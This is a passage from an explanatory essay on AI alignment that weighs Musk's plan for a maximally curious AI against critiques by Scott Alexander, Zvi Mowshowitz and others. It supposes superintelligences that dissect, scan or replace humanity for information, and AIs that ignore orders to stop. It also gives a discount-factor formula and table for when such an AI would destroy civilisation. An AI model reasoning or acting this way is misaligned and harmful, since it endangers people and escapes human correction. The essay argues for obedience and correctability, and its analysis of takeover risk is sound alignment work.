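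Scott Alexander quotes Musk's reasons for preferring curiosity to moral rules in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. One is that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use. Musk also worried that an AI taught what is good could flip to the opposite, which people call the Waluigi effect after the video-game character who is the reverse of the heroic Luigi.

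Musk has since restated the argument several times. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, he reasoned that an AI has to exist in order to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to last and spread. He said it would also want to see how humanity develops, and that killing everyone would end that chance while freeing resources for only a tiny number of extra robots. He called these outcomes "only probabilities" and didn't expect people to stay in control. Zhao Ying (赵颖) reports in *马斯克最新访谈* that when The Economist asked Musk in July whether the chance of AI ending humanity was still 10 to 20%, he didn't dispute the figure.

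In October Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a superintelligence would probably watch people from a distance, as people watch chimpanzees in a reserve, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (October 2026). In a second Huxiu translation (December 2026), he praises a different target, maximising humanity's overall freedom of action, which he once heard proposed at a conference. He also wants to teach AI to value freedom of thought and speech. He still favours curiosity, but he no longer seems to rely on it alone.

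Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed two of the curiosity rewards described earlier, had made a related argument in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He predicted that AIs would be fascinated by people as long as the AIs didn't understand life and civilisation. Later they would care more about one another and move into space, which has a billion times more sunlight than Earth. He said that people are smarter than frogs but don't want to exterminate them, though he accepted that people have wiped out many species by accident.

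He has kept to most of these views. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. The publisher's summary of Metacast's interview *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), recorded some time before its release, says this fascination would motivate them to protect life. In StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (July 2026), he doesn't repeat that point, but says he still believes people who choose to stay human will have no part in shaping the world.

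Musk's argument requires the AI to stay interested in people indefinitely, while Schmidhuber's requires it only until the AI leaves Earth. Schmidhuber said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it, as anybody does, and his own learning-progress reward fades in the same way. Once the interest ended, people's safety would depend on the AI having no use for Earth and not harming them by accident, and curiosity would no longer help with either.

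### What scientists do to fruit flies

Alexander likes the motive behind Musk's plan but thinks that a maximally curious AI would be dangerous and that nobody knows how to build one. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies.

An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might study happy people for a while and move on, as scientists have built colonies of contented rats and then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. The AI could also decide that leaving society intact is an inefficient way to study it. Alexander suggests that the AI might learn more, with less effort, by dissecting a few thousand people and then running simulations. He predicts that it would scan everyone, vaporise the originals,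 experiment on the copies until it lost interest, and finally take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

The details are partly a joke, but an agent rewarded only for information could still dissect what it studies, as the earlier example of the dissolved object showed. Alexander can't show that a superintelligence would reach these particular conclusions about people, but his examples do show that its interest in people wouldn't guarantee their safety.

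His other objection is that training might produce the wrong kind of curiosity. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it acts curious, and it learns to explore jungles and send probes to distant moons. Several goals would produce that behaviour. It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and it could make certain of the answer by emptying the solar system. It might care only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would complicate matters. Or it might measure interest by complexity and replace people with random noise, which is more complex by some definitions.

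Two of these have small counterparts in the experiments described earlier, where some agents froze or shot moving things to keep their beliefs steady and others watched static. The designers chose those rewards deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often training would produce them by mistake. The example about children is still a guess.

Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, makes a similar point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk switches between describing an AI that wants to understand the universe and one that wants to see interesting things happen. Mowshowitz argues that if the AI wants to understand where humanity is going, the question is easiest to answer if humanity has no future.

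In forum discussions of Musk's plan, critics also distinguished curiosity as a goal from curiosity as a means. An AI that wanted knowledge only as a means would have no lasting reason to spare people unless its other goals gave it one, so Musk's plan needs curiosity as a goal. But people are selective even about knowledge they want for its own sake, and find gossip more interesting than the number of electrons in a carbon atom. To make an AI find people interesting in the way people do, its developers would have to specify much of what people care about, which is the problem curiosity was supposed to avoid. Even a perfect copy of human taste might not be safe, because people are often more interested in conflict than in peace.

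### More interesting than what?

If the AI wants to learn only the fixed laws of human behaviour, it would learn less from each further century of history, unless people kept inventing things it couldn't have predicted. Musk expects them to, but a more capable AI would be harder to surprise.

An AI that wants to know the current state of the world would never run out of new information about eight billion people, but the same is true of hidden coin tosses. A machine that tossed a trillion coins a second would supply a trillion bits a second, and it would be much easier to maintain than a civilisation.

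So it matters what the AI could have instead of people. Suppose an intact civilisation gives the AI h bits of information a year. Destroying it for study would yield c bits at once, and whatever the AI then built from the same matter would yield a bits a year. If the AI multiplies the value of information by γ for each year of delay, it leaves people alone when

h > (1 − γ)c + γa.

The earlier rule for when an agent delays dissolving an object is the case where a is zero. The table shows how large h must be to save the civilisation when c is 1,000.

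| What would replace humanity | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rock (a = 0) | 500 | 10 | 1 |
| Something that yields 50 bits a year | 525 | 59.5 | 51 |
| Something that yields 200 bits a year | 600 | 208 | 200.8 |

A patient AI has less reason to dissect people but may have just as much reason to replace them. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the information from dissection stops mattering, and the AI only compares h, the information the civilisation supplies each year, with a, the information the alternative would supply. A patient AI would spare a civilisation that supplies 100 bits a year if the alternative is bare rock, but if the alternative supplies 200, even the most patient AI would replace the civilisation.

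Musk usually argues that humanity is more interesting than rocks. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel objected that people may be less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that extra robots would be copies of one another, so a few more would add almost nothing. As Mowshowitz replies, an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different. It would look for the best available use of the Earth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that use left people as they are.

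A better answer for Musk is that there is plenty of matter elsewhere. If an AI can build whatever it likes from Jupiter, it should count only what it would gain by using the Earth as well. For an AI that wants to learn laws, that gain might be tiny, because the thousandth robot colony would teach it little that the first 999 hadn't, while humanity would still be the only one of its kind. But an AI that lost interest in robot colonies because they had little left to teach it would eventually lose interest in humanity too. An AI that wanted news about the current state of things might never lose interest in people, but it wouldn't lose interest in coin machines either, so it would have a reason to use every planet to build more of them.

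The simulations give Musk some support, since some agents rewarded for information or surprise left moving things alone. But these agents faced roughly the choice between humanity and rocks, because none of them could build anything more interesting than what was already there. Nobody has published a comparable test with agents that could.

### Would a copy do?

If a record or simulation could replace humanity as a source of information, an AI would lose little information by destroying the original. Schmidhuber says researchers have arguably already uploaded a fly's brain, and that the simulated fly behaves much like the real one did. He adds that the copy may lack the rules by which the fly's neurons learn. An AI with a copy that lacked those rules could replay what the fly already knew how to do, but it couldn't find out how experience would have changed the fly.

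A simulation contains only what its builder knew or assumed, so an AI that understands people too poorly to simulate them well still needs real people to study. By about the time it can simulate them well, real people lose most of their value as a source of laws, though the AI could still learn what they happen to be doing now. Nobody knows how soon that would happen for something as complicated as a civilisation. Musk wants to store human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space in case civilisation on Earth fails. That makes sense as insurance, but it would also slightly reduce what a curious AI lost by destroying the people who produced that knowledge.

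An AI has a stronger reason to wait if it doesn't yet know what it will want to ask about people. It should be reluctant to lose the only civilisation it knows of, because no later discovery could bring that civilisation back. The same reasoning favours keeping a specimen sealed until a scan becomes available. This reasoning applies only if the AI realises in time that people may be worth studying, and only while it expects to have more questions.

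The argument also gives more reason to expect a curious AI to spare civilisation than to spare individual people. Civilisation is unique, but human bodies are similar enough that what an AI learned about anatomy from dissecting a few would apply to the rest. The few thousand people in Alexander's example are less than one in a million of those alive. An AI could take them without noticeably changing anything else it wanted to watch, and a purely curious one would have no other reason to hold back.

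### One value among several

Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, but it can't be the whole plan for keeping people safe. An AI could also value people directly. Patel pointed out that people are also trying to understand the universe, yet they aren't helping chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that people have set aside protected zones for chimpanzees. But people probably did that mostly because they care about chimpanzees, and only partly to study them.

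A second value protects people from a patient AI more reliably if it rewards the AI for every year they survive than if it penalizes the AI once for killing them. In the example above, where γ is 0.99 and the replacement yields 200 bits a year against humanity's 100, a single penalty would have to exceed 10,800 bits to stop the AI from destroying humanity. If γ were 0.999, the penalty would have to exceed 100,800 bits, because a more patient AI gives more weight to the extra information it would gain in later years. A yearly reward would only have to be about 108 bits in the first case and about 101 in the second.

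Developers would still have to define carefully what the AI should value about people. An AI that valued only their existence could keep them in tanks. Valuing people's freedom of action, the target Musk praised in December, would rule out the tanks, but most of the protection would then come from that value rather than from curiosity. Curiosity would add a little protection when people were interesting and work against them when something else was more interesting.

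Alexander would rather have AI follow orders first. Someone who tells an obedient AI to be maximally curious can also tell it to stop when it starts dissecting people, while an AI built to be curious above all has no reason to listen. He also thinks the Waluigi effect, in which an AI trained toward one goal flips to the opposite, is a poor reason to avoid teaching an AI right from wrong. There is little evidence for it, and it would apply equally to curiosity, producing an AI that prefers moon dust to cities.

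He admits that obedience has the same training problem, since developers can't be sure an AI has learned the goal they meant. But they can test obedience every day on ordinary work, and an obedient AI lets them change their minds. Fixing a superintelligence's final goal could be irreversible, and people would be doing it before they knew what the goal leads to.
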